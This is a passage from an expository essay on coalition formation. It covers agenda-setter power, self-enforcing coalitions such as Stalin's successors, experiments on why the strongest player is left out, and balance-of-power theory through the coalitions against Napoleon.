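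This protection depends on the procedure. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* points out that Congress often uses agendas of a different type than this literature assumes. If the setter can use every type that common parliamentary practice allows, the agenda's influence grows again, even when everyone votes strategically.

Ali and colleagues drop the fixed list. Their setter chooses each proposal after seeing the result of the previous vote and can't make binding promises about later proposals. The voters foresee this. Only the setter may propose, everyone knows everyone else's preferences, and the number of rounds is limited and known.

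With three rounds and the four policies above, the setter gets w. Working backwards shows why. With one round left, the setter can move the group one step along the chain, from z to y, from y to x or from x to w. With two rounds left, the setter can move it two steps, so a group at z ends up at x and a group at y ends up at w. If the setter proposes y in the first round, accepting it therefore leads to w and rejecting it leads to x. Voters 1 and 3 prefer w to x, so they vote for y, even though voter 1 ranks y last.

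All three voters would be better off if they agreed to reject every proposal and keep z. But if z were still in place in the last round, the setter would propose y, and voters 2 and 3 would both gain by breaking the agreement.

In general, the setter has nearly dictatorial power if there are enough rounds and the problem is "manipulable". Whatever the starting point, the setter then obtains its favourite policy or one arbitrarily close to it. A problem is manipulable if, for every policy except the setter's favourite, there is another that both the setter and a majority prefer. When there are three or more issues and voters judge policies by their distance from an ideal point, almost every pattern of preferences meets this condition. Any problem meets it if the setter can add transfers of money.

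Three rounds are enough when the votes are about dividing money. Suppose three voters start with 50, 30 and 20 units and the setter has nothing. The table shows the final division, leaving out the tiny amounts the setter might add to win a vote.

| Rounds | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Agenda-setter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| One | 0 | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Two | 0 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
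| Three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

With one round, the setter takes the largest share, which is voter 1's, and wins the other two votes with a tiny bonus. With two rounds, voter 1 expects to get nothing if the first proposal fails, so voter 1 will help take voter 2's share in return for almost nothing. With three rounds, voters 1 and 2 both expect to get nothing if the first proposal fails, so they will help take voter 3's share. Three rounds are enough for the setter to take almost everything in a body of any size if a proposal needs no more than two-thirds of the votes. Stricter rules require more rounds, but the setter can still take almost everything as long as no voter has a veto.

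Ali and colleagues also cite research finding that committee chairs in the US Congress have disproportionate influence on policy, and a separate study finding that interest groups give more money to legislators with authority over procedure. Both findings fit the theory, though such influence is far less than dictatorship.

### What limits an agenda-setter

If there is only one issue, the setter has much less power. Suppose the current tax rate is 25 percent, the setter wants 60, and the three voters want 20, 30 and 40. The middle voter will accept any rate between 25 and 35, because it is closer to 30 than the current rate is. The setter can therefore get just under 35, but more rounds won't help, because two of the three voters will oppose any further increase. This gives the setter a reason to bundle the tax with other issues, as Powell's amendment in effect did with the school bill. In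 the model, the setter can gain even by reopening issues already settled the way the setter wants.

The setter's power also depends on whether there is a deadline. Other theorists have studied a setter who can keep making proposals indefinitely. In the example with four policies, this setter can move the group from z to y but no further. Voters at y would like to move to x, but they refuse because the setter could then go on to w, and a majority prefers y to w. The setter would gain from promising to stop at x, but nobody would believe the promise. This commitment problem protects the voters here. Ali and colleagues infer that a setter may benefit from creating a deadline, for example by manufacturing a crisis.

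The models also assume that people will help ruin someone else for a trivial gain, but laboratory subjects are reluctant to do this. In an experiment by Marco Battaglini and Thomas Palfrey, committees of three repeatedly divided money, and each division stayed in force if the next proposal failed. In theory, whoever was proposing should eventually have taken everything. When players could propose any division, they often chose equal shares. In a later experiment with the same design, a single player almost never took everything. Because proposers changed at random, these experiments did not directly test a permanent setter. Still, people who often refuse a third of the money seem unlikely to let one take all of it.

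Voters might also protect themselves by forming a bloc. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023), the published version of the paper, leaves open how much this would weaken the setter. In the example with money, voters 1 and 2 could agree to reject anything that leaves either of them with less than they have. Every majority includes at least one of them, so the setter could take at most voter 3's 20 units. This small counter-coalition has the usual weakness that a member can gain by defecting. In the last round, the setter can offer voter 2 slightly more than 30 for help in taking voter 1's 50, and voter 2 gains by accepting. The bloc would protect its members if it could bind them to the agreement, but it may fail if it relies on promises.

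The voters could also get rid of the setter. *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* describes an experiment by Agranov, Tergiman and Christopher Cotton in which a proposer could stay in the post from round to round only with the support of a majority of the other members. Proposers stayed for long stretches and took more than the others, usually paying the same partners the same amounts. The standard theory, which assumes that players ignore the past, predicts that proposers would change often. In a second version, chance picked a new proposer every round, and most groups divided the money equally among all their members.

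This is the closest these experiments come to an actor who keeps winning, and the power to remove the proposer did not prevent it. A possible reason is that a partner who is paid every round could lose those payments under a new proposer. Unlike the voters in the theoretical models, these partners received a real share, so the proposer stayed in power by taking less than the models would allow.

An empty core can therefore threaten or help a serial winner, depending on who controls the order of proposals and decides when they end. A winner with that control can recruit excluded players into the next majority while offering them little in return. If the winner lacks it, the excluded players can make their own offers, and the winner's partners can accept them. A legislature's rules may let one person decide what comes to a vote, but states looking for allies have no chair who can block a rival's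 offer.

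## Why the strongest player is left out

Strong players sometimes find it harder than weak ones to get into a winning coalition, even though a strong ally makes victory more likely. Weaker players may fear that a strong ally will turn on them after the victory, when nobody is left to help them. They may also expect a strong ally to demand too much. A strong player can reduce its demands, but a partner who fears betrayal needs some kind of guarantee.

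### Partners who might be next

In 2008 the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin published a model of coalitions in dictatorships. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) restates it in simpler form. Each player has a known amount of power, and any group with more than half of the total can eliminate everyone else. The survivors can then do the same to one another, and no court or constitution enforces promises. When the eliminations stop, the remaining players share the spoils in proportion to their power.

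Under these rules, a player deciding whether to join an attack has to consider what its partners will do afterwards. A coalition is self-enforcing if no subgroup is both able and willing to expel the rest. A subgroup is able to do so if it has more than half of the coalition's power. It is willing only if it would itself be self-enforcing, because otherwise some of its members would be expelled next, and they would refuse to take part.

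This definition works, despite looking circular, if one begins with the smallest groups. A single player is self-enforcing. Two players are not, unless they are exactly equal, because the stronger can expel the weaker. Three players are self-enforcing as long as none has more than half of the power. Any two could expel the third, but the stronger of the two would then expel the weaker, so the weaker won't take part.

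In a larger group, the outcome depends on which subgroups with more than half of the power are self-enforcing. If none is, everyone stays. If one is, it expels the others and becomes the ruling coalition. If several are, the one with the least combined power rules, because a player who belongs to more than one of them gets the largest share there.

| Powers | Majority that could expel the rest and hold together | Who rules |
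|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | None | Everyone |
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4, 5 |
| 2, 4, 7, 10 | 4, 7, 10 | 4, 7, 10 |
| 3, 4, 5, 10, 20 | None | Everyone |

If three players have powers of 3, 4 and 5, the two strongest could expel the weakest. The player with 4 would see its share rise from a third to four-ninths, but the player with 5 would then expel it too. The player with 4 therefore refuses, and all three remain.

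Now add a player with 10. The total is 22, and the three weaker players have a majority with 12 between them. Their coalition would also be stable afterwards, so they expel the player with 10. That player can't prevent this by recruiting two of them first. Even the strongest pair, the players with 4 and 5, have only 9 between them, so the player with 10 could expel both once the three had won, and neither will join.

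The player with 10 does better against 2, 4 and 7. These three have 13 of the 23 units and could expel it, but the player with 7 would then outweigh the other two and expel them, so the players with 2 and 4 won't risk it. The players with 4 and 7 can safely join the player with 10, because together they outweigh it. This coalition is larger than Riker's size principle predicts, since 7 and 10 alone would be a majority, but the player with 7 needs the player with 4 for protection against the player with 10.

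With five players, the strongest has 20 of the total of 42, slightly less than half. The other four could expel it, but the second-strongest, with 10, knows that it would be expelled next, so it keeps the strongest in power.

By definition, a player with more than half of all the power can rule alone, and any other player can rule only with partners who together outweigh it. In general, therefore, the strongest player rules only if it can win alone or is weak enough to be a safe partner. Even a safe partner may be left out. If the player with 10 in the second example had 8 instead, it could rule safely with the players with 4 and 5, but they would still choose the player with 3 because that would give them larger shares.

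### Stalin's heirs

Egorov and Sonin's survey applies the last example to the Soviet leadership in 1953. Stalin has 20 units of power and Lavrenty Beria, who ran the security police, has 10. Nikita Khrushchev, Georgy Malenkov and Nikolai Bulganin have 3, 4 and 5. All five can coexist while Stalin lives. Stalin's death in March 1953 left the four players of the second example. By the end of June the other three had arrested Beria, and he was dead before the end of the year.

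The story fits the model well, but nobody measured these men's power. People who already knew how the struggle ended chose the numbers, and different numbers would change the predicted outcome. If the strongest of the three weaker men had 8 units of power instead of 5, the model would put Beria in the ruling coalition. If Beria had 13 and the others kept their 3, 4 and 5, he would rule alone. His colleagues also had a simpler reason to act, since he headed the security police and could have had any of them arrested.

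The later events fit the model less well. According to the model, the three survivors should have stayed together, but Malenkov lost the premiership to Bulganin in 1955, and Khrushchev took it from Bulganin in 1958. Their relative power may have changed by then, but if power isn't measured, the model can explain any outcome that way.

The predictions can also depend on very small differences in power. When all players have exactly equal power, a group of two or four is self-enforcing and a group of three isn't, because two of the three can expel the third and then neither can expel the other. If their powers differ even slightly, groups of three and seven are self-enforcing and groups of two and four are not. Members of a real junta can hardly know their own power that precisely.

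Egorov and Sonin also cite research on African governments, whose ruling coalitions are relatively large and represent ethnic groups roughly in proportion to their size. This agrees with the model in that its ruling coalitions need not be minimal, but it is not evidence that coalitions exclude the strongest player.

### When the stronger side can lose

Stalin's own rise is harder to explain. After Lenin died in 1924, seven men shared the leadership. Stalin first joined Zinoviev and Kamenev against Trotsky, who seemed the likely heir. He then defeated Zinoviev and Kamenev with the help of Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky, while Trotsky stayed out of the fight. Stalin removed Trotsky next, and by 1930 he had turned on his three remaining allies. This couldn't have happened if everyone had reasoned like the players in the 2008 model, because each set of partners would have foreseen its own removal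 and refused to help.

Polborn and Polborn (2025), in *Power Consolidation*, offer an explanation that doesn't require the partners to be foolish. In their model, the stronger side usually wins a fight but can lose. An attacking side with combined power a beats a defending side with combined power d with probability

a^α / (a^α + d^α),

where α measures how reliably strength decides the outcome. If α is very large, the stronger side almost always wins, as in the 2008 model.

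Suppose the players again have 3, 4 and 5, and α is 2. If the two stronger players attack the weakest, they win with probability 81/90, or 90 percent. If they win, they then fight each other, and the player with 4 wins with probability 16/41, or about 39 percent. This player therefore has a 35 percent chance of winning both fights and ending up with everything, slightly better than the 33 percent it would have received in peace. So it joins the attack, although it knows that its partner will turn on it and probably win.

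The two weaker players, by contrast, won't combine against the strongest, because the player with 3 would have a 24 percent chance of becoming sole ruler, slightly less than its 25 percent share in peace. In this example, uncertainty makes the strongest player an acceptable partner, and the weakest player becomes the target.

The strongest player is in more danger when the stronger side almost always wins a fight. The middle player can then attack it without first getting anyone's agreement. The weakest player would have preferred peace, but if it stays out, the strongest will probably win and attack it next. It does better to help the middle player, who would be a weaker opponent in the final fight. Polborn and Polborn find that most three-way divisions of power are unstable in one of these ways. A division is stable only if all three players differ greatly in strength and α is neither too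 high nor too low.

Even in theory, the other players don't always remove the strongest one. Stalin's early partners may have taken a reasonable gamble or misjudged him. Polborn and Polborn write that few observers in 1924 would have picked him as the most powerful member of the leadership.

### Seven votes or nine

In *Too Big to Prevail*, Ke, Morath and colleagues (2021) tested whether people avoid a partner who might exploit them later. Historical cases can't settle this because nobody knows how much power each person had, but in a laboratory at Wuhan University the researchers could assign the power themselves. The 240 participants played 15 rounds in groups of four, with new random groups each round. In every group, one strong player had either 7 or 9 votes and three weak players had 4 each. A coalition with more than half of the votes won a prize to divide among its members.

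The strong player needs one weak partner to win, whether it has 7 votes or 9, and the weak players can win without it only if all three unite. The two extra votes therefore don't help it form a majority, and its Shapley value is the same in both cases. The Shapley value measures a player's power by how often its arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one when players join one at a time in random order.

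If the strong player comes first, it has no majority, and if it comes last, the three weak players have already won. Its votes create a majority only if it comes second or third, so it is decisive in two of the four positions and has a Shapley value of one-half. The weak players share the other half equally, so each has one-sixth. These values are the same for 7 votes and for 9.

The strong players differed in their power to divide the prize after a coalition formed. In the binding version of the game, players agreed on a coalition and a division at the same time. In the delayed version, they first formed a coalition and then voted on the division, which needed more than two-thirds of the coalition's votes. A strong player with 7 votes that joins one weak player with 4 holds 64 percent of the coalition's votes, so the weak player can block any division it dislikes. A strong player with 9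 votes holds 69 percent in the same pairing and can take the whole prize.

The Shapley value, applied again inside each coalition, implies that a weak player should expect half of the prize from a strong partner with 7 votes and nothing from one with 9. Three weak players who join together must all agree, so each should expect a third. A weak player should therefore want the partner with 7 votes and avoid the one with 9.

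In another delayed version, players could also send nonbinding messages about how they meant to divide the prize. The table shows how often the strong player belonged to the winning coalition and its average share of the prize, including rounds in which it got nothing.

| Division of the prize | 7 votes: in coalition | 7 votes: average share | 9 votes: in coalition | 9 votes: average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
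| Binding | 86% | 57% | 96% | 64% |
| Delayed | 93% | 48% | 49% | 32% |
| Delayed, with messages | 91% | 56% | 40% | 25% |

The extra votes cut the strong player's chance of being in the winning coalition almost in half when the division was delayed, but did it no harm when the division was binding. The weak players avoided the strong player from the start. They proposed a two-member coalition with it in 65 percent of their opening proposals when it had 7 votes, but in only 18 percent when it had 9.

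The effect was smaller than the theory predicted, because some players with 9 votes found a partner when none should have. They were often generous, and took the whole prize in only 43 percent of their two-member coalitions. Their partners received 26 percent on average, not far below the third they could have had with the other weak players. Players who were too strong lost most or all of their advantage, but they did no worse than the weak players. In the delayed game, a player with 9 votes earned 32 percent of the prize on average and a weak player 23 percent. With messages, they earned the same.

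Players with 9 votes could use messages to promise a partner a fair share, but weak players had good reason to ignore them. The players with 9 votes broke 56 percent of their promises by later proposing less for the partner than they had announced. On average, they asked for 49 percent of the prize in their messages and 70 percent once the coalition had formed.

Messages did change the bargain with a 7-vote player, but in the other direction. Weak players competed to be that player's partner by promising to accept less, and the partner's average share fell from 49 to 38 percent.

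Two design choices affect how widely the results apply. Ke and colleagues chose the two-thirds rule so that 9 votes would be decisive inside a pair, and a different rule would have changed how many votes made a player dangerous to a partner. They also reshuffled the groups every round, so players couldn't build a reputation or punish someone who had cheated them. Outside the laboratory, a strong player could gradually earn trust by keeping its word, and would have even more trouble finding partners if it broke it.

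Parliaments may be more like the game with 7 votes. A junior partner can usually bring down a government by leaving it, so the larger party can't take everything after the cabinet forms. Ke and colleagues suggest that this explains an old finding by Eric Browne and Mark Franklin that small parties in coalitions with few members get more ministries than their size would justify. Some of the surplus may be rounding, since a small party can't hold half a ministry. If Ke and colleagues are right, a dominant party in a parliament should have little trouble finding partners, though it may have to give them extra ministries.

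### Learning to be careful

Other experiments suggest that people need time to learn whom to avoid. Jandoc (2016), in *Power, Sharing Rules, and Stability in Coalition Formation*, tested a simplified game of self-enforcing coalitions. Many players were short-sighted at first, but over time they played more strategically and closer to the theory's predictions. A dangerous partner may therefore do best early on, before the others have learned what happens after a victory.

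That early advantage could be hard to reverse. In *Lords and Vassals* (Akerlof, Li and Yeo, 2020), players competed for positions of power, and those in power could reward supporters through patronage. Power tended to accumulate. Akerlof, Li and Yeo (2024) later found that the gap between how often men and women won grew from round to round, and they argue that a vicious circle magnified small differences in style of play.

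These results don't contradict the experiment in Wuhan, but they limit what one can infer from it. Each round there began afresh, and a winner couldn't use one prize to buy support for the next. Weak players can avoid a strong one if they all start again on equal terms, but they may find it much harder when the strong player already has followers to reward.

### What a strong partner costs

Strong players also lose partners in games where they could never betray anyone. The sociologist Theodore Caplow argued in the 1950s that in a group of three, the two weaker members would unite against the strongest if together they could control it. Experimenters tested this with a modified version of the board game pachisi. One player had a weight of 3 and the other two had weights of 2, and each roll of the die moved every player forward by the number rolled times that player's weight. The strongest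 player always won unless two players combined their weights and agreed how to share the prize. In one set of games, each weaker player joined more than 85 percent of the coalitions, while the strongest joined only 29 percent.

Psychologists call this the "strength is weakness" effect. The simplest explanation is that strong players were confused. They won whenever no coalition formed, so they may have been slow to see that they needed one. Or the weaker players may have wanted to correct an unfair advantage. Both explanations depend on the strongest player being able to win alone, as in the board game.

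In 1961 William Gamson, another sociologist, proposed a different reason that applies more widely. People expect partners to share a prize in proportion to what each contributes. Suppose A has 4 units of some resource, B has 3 and C has 2, and any coalition with at least 5 wins 100. Every pair qualifies, so this is the same game of three players and 100 units described at the start, and each player's Shapley value is one-third. Although the resources don't affect who can win, they affect what people think is fair.

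| Coalition | A expects | B expects | C expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 57 | 43 | – |
| A and C | 67 | – | 33 |
| B and C | – | 60 | 40 |

B expects 60 from allying with C but only 43 from allying with A, and C expects 40 from allying with B but only 33 from allying with A. B and C therefore choose each other and leave A out, although A has the most to contribute.

Earlier experiments on the effect often had few participants, and many used imaginary money. *Strength Is Still a Weakness in Coalition Formation* (Wissink, van Beest and colleagues, 2021) repeated the 4-3-2 game with more people and with payments that depended on the result. In each group, three participants played landowners with 4, 3 and 2 acres, who could combine their land to sell at least 5 acres to a developer for 100,000 euros. All three simultaneously made an offer to one of the others, then saw every offer and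 chose one that included them. They repeated this until two people chose the same offer. Students in a laboratory formed 52 groups, and workers recruited on the online platform Mechanical Turk formed another 80.

| Coalition | Students | Online workers |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 6 |
| A and C | 15 | 22 |
| B and C | 35 | 52 |

A was in 17 of the 52 coalitions (33 percent) among the students and 28 of the 80 (35 percent) online. If pairs had formed at random, A would have been in two-thirds of them. B was in a little over 70 percent in both experiments, and C was in more than 90 percent. The article also gives rates of 19 and 15 percent for A, but they don't match its own counts of coalitions.

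A received slightly more than half of the money when it got into a coalition, but this didn't make up for the times it was shut out. Among the students, A averaged about 18 of every 100 units, B averaged 40, and C, which had the least land, averaged 42. The online results were almost the same.

Much of this seems to be due to what players asked for. In their first offers, A wanted about 60 of the 100 units for itself, B a little over 55 and C about 42. Wissink and colleagues compared the first offers from A and B in each group. Across the two experiments, A got into the coalition in 20 of the 32 groups where it had asked for less than B (63 percent, close to the rate expected by chance), but in only 17 of the 72 groups where B had asked for less.

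These comparisons don't prove that lower demands cause inclusion, because the people who asked for less may have differed in other ways. A's demands also don't fully explain why it was left out, since A got in only 8 times out of 28 when its offer was as good as B's. B and C had also sent only 31 of their 282 first offers to A, before they could see what A would ask for. They apparently expected a strong partner to demand more. In a third study, Wissink and colleagues asked 320 people about an imaginary negotiation between parties with 3, 2 and 2 seats, and those who spoke for a small party expected the large one to claim more.

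All the landowners played only once. Earlier work cited by Wissink and colleagues indicates that the effect weakens as people gain experience with such games, presumably because they learn that the extra resources are worth nothing. Jandoc found the reverse for betrayal. With experience, players may stop avoiding a strong partner they merely expect to be greedy and start avoiding one who is really dangerous.

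The binding game in Wuhan shows that people will accept a small share to join a strong partner if their alternatives are poor. The weak partner accepted only about a third of the prize, and the strong player was still in nearly every winning coalition. A weak player who refused could hope for no more than a third anyway, and only by joining both of the other weak players. In the 4-3-2 game, B could get 55 or more by joining C, so A demanded too much.

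### Skill instead of votes

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling questioned the assumption that bargaining favours "the powerful, the strong, or the skillful". He thought these qualities could often be a disadvantage. The experiments on coalitions mostly tested strength, because the experimenters assigned players votes, weights and acres. The idea that partners would also avoid an exceptionally skilled player still rests mostly on reasoning.

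One reason to leave out the strongest player is fear of betrayal. A player with 9 votes is dangerous because it can outvote its partner. A skilled player with one vote can't do that, and a partner that also has one vote can block whatever it proposes. The skilled player becomes dangerous when it can recruit someone else to replace the partner, so its partners should count the votes of everyone it could recruit as well as its own. Skill works much like extra votes when there are many potential recruits, but hardly matters when the two partners can settle everything between themselves. A serial winner is therefore likely to be a safer ally in a small, closed pact than in a large assembly where new majorities are always available.

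Partners who don't notice the skill won't fear it, which may be how Stalin kept finding allies.

When a strong player is left out for asking too much, negotiating skill might even solve the problem. In the land game, A asked for 60 units when a lower demand would probably have earned it more. If asking for 45 had got A into two out of three coalitions, it would have averaged 30 units instead of 18. A skilled negotiator would presumably work this out. But a reputation for driving hard bargains could have the same effect as a large holding of land, so that the others make their offers elsewhere before the negotiator has asked for anything. The negotiator would then have to make a modest demand known early, and the results from equal offers suggest that it may have to be clearly better than what a weaker rival offers.

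Modest demands don't relieve the fear of betrayal, since a player can ask for little today and take more tomorrow. In Wuhan, players with 9 votes asked for only about half in their messages and still missed most of the winning coalitions. They regained their appeal when they couldn't change the division later. Outside the laboratory, somebody has to enforce such a division, or the weaker partners have to keep some means of punishing a breach. Egorov and Sonin summarize Roger Myerson's 2008 model of the second arrangement, in which a leader accepts limits on his authority and his lieutenants support him only as long as he observes them. The limits make him more attractive to follow, because without them nobody could count on a reward after the victory.

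Ke and colleagues apply the same reasoning to territories that might join a larger country. They argue that Puerto Ricans have voted for US statehood partly because the US constitution protects small states, while Taiwan resists unification with China partly because Beijing can't bind itself to respect Taiwan's autonomy. The two cases differ in many other ways, including the kind of government on offer, so they illustrate the idea but can't test it.

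A player who is too strong could also destroy part of its own power to become a credible ally, as players may do in an extension of the 2008 model that Polborn and Polborn cite. In the worked example, where the others have 3, 4 and 5, the player with 10 would have to give up more than half its power, dropping below 5, before the others preferred it as a partner. The player with 5 would then be the strongest of the four, and the others would leave that player out.

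## When states unite against the leading power

Kenneth Waltz expected states to be wary of a strong partner, as the weak players in the Wuhan experiment were. No government stands above states to protect them, so each must secure its own survival. A state that becomes much stronger than the rest could conquer them, and it cannot guarantee that it never will. The others therefore balance against it. Waltz thought that lesser states, if free to choose, would join the weaker side, where their help matters more and their allies are less dangerous.

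Waltz did not expect rivals to unite against the strongest contender in every kind of politics. When politicians compete to lead a party, several may combine against the front-runner early on, but once someone looks like the winner, most of the others back that person. They risk little by doing so, because the losers keep their seats and may get a ministry, whereas a state that lets a rival win may lose its independence. Waltz's argument therefore implies that balancing depends on how much the losers have to fear, and that someone who keeps winning in ordinary domestic politics should attract followers as long as losing to them isn't disastrous.

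### Power or threat

Stephen Walt revised balance-of-power theory because many states had allied with the stronger side. In both world wars, the states that united against Germany were together far more powerful than Germany. During the Cold War, most of the other rich industrial countries sided with the United States, although it was the stronger superpower. If states responded only to power, some of these allies should have joined the weaker side.

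Walt argued that states balance against threat, so a rival's nearness and apparent intentions matter as well as its strength. The Soviet Union could seem more threatening than the United States because it had a large army in the middle of Europe and had imposed governments on its neighbours, while the United States was an ocean away. He also expected very weak states to bandwagon more often, since they add little to a defensive alliance and a strong neighbour can punish them quickly.

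Adding intentions makes the theory fit more cases, but it also makes the theory harder to disprove, because a scholar who sees an alliance can always suppose that its members felt threatened. A proper test needs separate evidence of what officials feared before they chose sides.

A state might get its way at one conference after another without adding a single soldier. Waltz's version gives the others no reason to balance until those successes bring in territory, money or troops. Walt's version allows for earlier opposition, because rivals may infer from the record that the state has aggressive aims. But good persuaders can influence how aggressive they seem. Walt's version therefore predicts opposition to persuaders who frighten people, and the most skilful may not frighten them. Neither version implies that rivals will unite against an actor simply because it keeps winning.

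### How a weak state can survive

Game theorists asked the narrower question of whether self-interest alone can keep every state alive. Niou and Ordeshook (1990), in *Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, studied states that want as much of some resource as possible and use it to defeat one another, with nobody to enforce agreements. They concluded that such a system is stable in "at least one world", though an abstract one.

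*Balance of Power and System Stability* (Van Belle, 1998) defines a system as stable when every state can guarantee its own continued existence, and as resource stable when every state can also keep everything it has. A stable system can therefore include wars and large losses of territory, as long as every state survives.

The models assume that any coalition with more than half of all resources can defeat everyone else. A state can expect to survive if it belongs to at least one minimal winning coalition, because some group of states would need it to win. Suppose four states have 100, 95, 90 and 15 units. Any two of the three large states have a majority, and the small one can never turn a losing side into a winning one, so its Shapley value is zero. The large states can divide its 15 units among themselves without any of them coming near half of the total, so none of them has a reason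 to object. Poland was in a somewhat similar position in the late eighteenth century, when Russia, Prussia and Austria divided it in three stages.

Even a state that others need may have to give up resources to survive. Suppose A, B and C have 120, 100 and 80 units, 300 in all. Any two of them can defeat the third. A and B threaten to divide C so that each ends up with exactly half of the total, which would leave neither able to conquer the other. C can prevent this by giving A 30 units.

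| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 120 | 100 | 80 |
| A and B divide C | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| C gives A 30 units instead | 150 | 100 | 50 |

A gets 150 units whether it fights or accepts C's gift, and the gift spares it a war. Gratitude can't be relied on to stop A from attacking later, but B now has a strong reason to protect C. If A took even one more unit, it would have a majority and could destroy both of them, so B has to help C whenever A attacks. Together, B and C have 150 units, exactly enough to hold A off. B can't attack C either, because C could respond by surrendering a few more units to A, which would then destroy B.

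In this example, the leader's victim helps it grow, and the leader meets firm resistance only when its next gain would be decisive. An actor that keeps winning could therefore gain a lot before anyone has to stop it.

In *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, Wagner (1986) got a similar result from a game in which states can't give resources away. Two states attack a third, which can direct its forces against only one, so the other attacker takes resources unopposed. As that attacker approaches half of all resources, its partner has to change sides to save itself. The victim loses resources but survives.

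Wagner accepted that a victim would do better by handing over the resources at once, but only if nobody could react before the transfer was complete. In the example above, B would see C's offer and could make one of its own. B and C would both prefer to unite against A before it reached 150, so buying off the leader works best when it is quick or secret.

According to Wagner, systems with two to five states can be stable, and three is in one sense the most stable number. Among the distributions of power that lead to peace, the more stable ones are unequal. States might also be less secure if they could make binding agreements. The victim in Wagner's game survives because its attackers can't trust each other over the division of its resources, and a binding agreement on the division would let them eliminate it. The inability to make binding promises therefore hinders groups of attackers as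 well as counter-coalitions.

These calculations leave out geography. A state with the casting vote on paper gains little from it if it can't get an army to the battlefield. An island state may be able to help either side on a continent while being hard to invade, but a state in the middle has to worry about several neighbours at once. Niou and Ordeshook (1987) added such differences to their model in *The Geographical Imperatives of the Balance of Power in 3-Country Systems* and found that only particular countries could act as the balancer in a stable system. Their example was Britain in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Ordeshook, Niou and Rose (1989) later found that the roles of balancer and central power conflict.

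### Join, side with the attacker or wait

In these models, a majority always beats a minority. Robert Powell, in *In the Shadow of Power* (1999), modeled three states fighting wars that either side could win, and found no general tendency to balance. When one state attacks another, the third is more likely to win if it joins the stronger side, but it will then have to bargain with a stronger partner than if it had joined the weaker side.

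A much simpler calculation than Powell's shows how closely these considerations can cancel out. Suppose A has 5 units of strength, B has 4 and C has 3, and A has attacked B. Each side's chance of winning is proportional to its strength, and the winners divide everything in proportion to their individual strengths. If C stays out, the winner absorbs the loser and then fights C. The table gives C's expected share of all resources.

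| C's choice | Allies' strengths simply add up | Allies fight 20% better together | Allies fight 20% worse together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join B | 25% | 26.9% | 22.6% |
| Join A | 25% | 26.5% | 23.1% |
| Stay out | 25% | 25% | 25% |

If an alliance is exactly as strong as its members' strengths added together, C has no reason to prefer balancing, joining the attacker or staying out. Balancing is the best choice if allies make each other more effective. If they get in each other's way, C should stay out, or join the attacker if it has to take part. Any damage that A and B do to each other makes waiting more attractive. The differences between the options are small enough for geography, an old grudge or a bribe to decide what C does.

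Gallop (2016), in *More Dangerous than Dyads*, showed that three states may go to war in conditions where two would always find a settlement they both preferred. This is consistent with Wagner's results, because a system can be both stable and violent. Wagner (1994), in *Peace, War, and the Balance of Power*, noted that scholars had variously argued that equal power prevents war, that unequal power prevents it and that the distribution makes no difference. Each claim follows from some plausible set of assumptions. Theory alone therefore doesn't seem to settle whether states actually unite against a leader, and finding out requires counting how often they do.

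### Five centuries in Europe

Levy and Thompson (2002), in *Hegemonic Threats and Great Power Balancing in Europe, 1494/5-2000*, observed that scholars had rarely, if ever, systematically tested the claim that states unite against the leading power. Most of the debate had relied on famous cases, such as the alliances against Louis XIV of France and against Germany in the two world wars.

Levy and Thompson's research on the European great powers supports a limited version of the theory that states unite against the leading power. In *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (2007), they report that the great powers systematically balanced against land powers that came close to dominating Europe, but not against leading land powers that were weaker than that.

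So a state could win several wars and become the leading land power in Europe without facing a hostile coalition until it went considerably further. This fits the example of A, B and C fairly well, where the others have to resist only when the leader is about to gain a majority. It fits less well with the belief that every success creates resistance.

Five centuries of data include only a handful of would-be conquerors, and the years within one conqueror's career are hardly independent of each other. A count of alliances also can't show whether an alliance was large enough or whether its members fought. The wars against France between 1792 and 1815 show how much both matter.

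### The coalitions against Napoleon

Historians usually count seven coalitions against revolutionary and Napoleonic France. The first began before Napoleon was well known, and he took power during the second. The table shows which of the other four great powers fought in each.

| Coalition | Austria | Britain | Prussia | Russia | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 1792–97 | Yes | From 1793 | Until 1795 | No | Austria made peace |
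| Second, 1798–1802 | Until 1801 | Yes | No | Until 1799 | Britain also made peace |
| Third, 1805 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Austria made peace |
| Fourth, 1806–07 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Prussia and Russia made peace |
| Fifth, 1809 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Austria made peace |
| Sixth, 1813–14 | From August 1813 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Napoleon abdicated |
| Seventh, 1815 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Napoleon abdicated again |

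The first five coalitions against revolutionary and Napoleonic France failed. In each, at least one of the four other great powers (Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia) stayed out, and the others gave up one at a time. Britain was the most persistent, but its army was too small to defeat France on the continent.

The coalitions of 1805 and 1806 failed partly because Napoleon moved so quickly. In October 1805, he surrounded an Austrian army at Ulm before the Russians could reach it, and in December he beat the Austrians and Russians together at Austerlitz. A year later he destroyed most of the Prussian army within weeks, again before Russian help arrived. On paper these coalitions could field enormous forces, but Napoleon usually fought only part of them.

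Napoleon also used land and titles to win support. In 1805 he offered Prussia Hanover, a German territory that belonged to the British king, to keep it neutral. Prussia took it and was soon at war with Britain. Bavaria and Württemberg fought on Napoleon's side in 1805, and he made their rulers kings and gave them Austrian land. When Russia made peace at Tilsit in 1807, it became France's ally and was then free to take Finland from Sweden. In 1812, after further defeats, Austria and Prussia supplied troops for Napoleon's invasion of Russia. Some of this cooperation came from fear and some from greed, and it's often difficult to tell which.

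*Balancing, Stability, and War* claims that states did not balance against Napoleonic France until 1813–15, although France threatened them at least as much as the Soviet Union threatened its opponents after 1945. The article also rejects a common explanation for this contrast, that there were several great powers in Napoleon's time and only two after 1945. It argues that both periods were bipolar in threat, but neither was bipolar in power.

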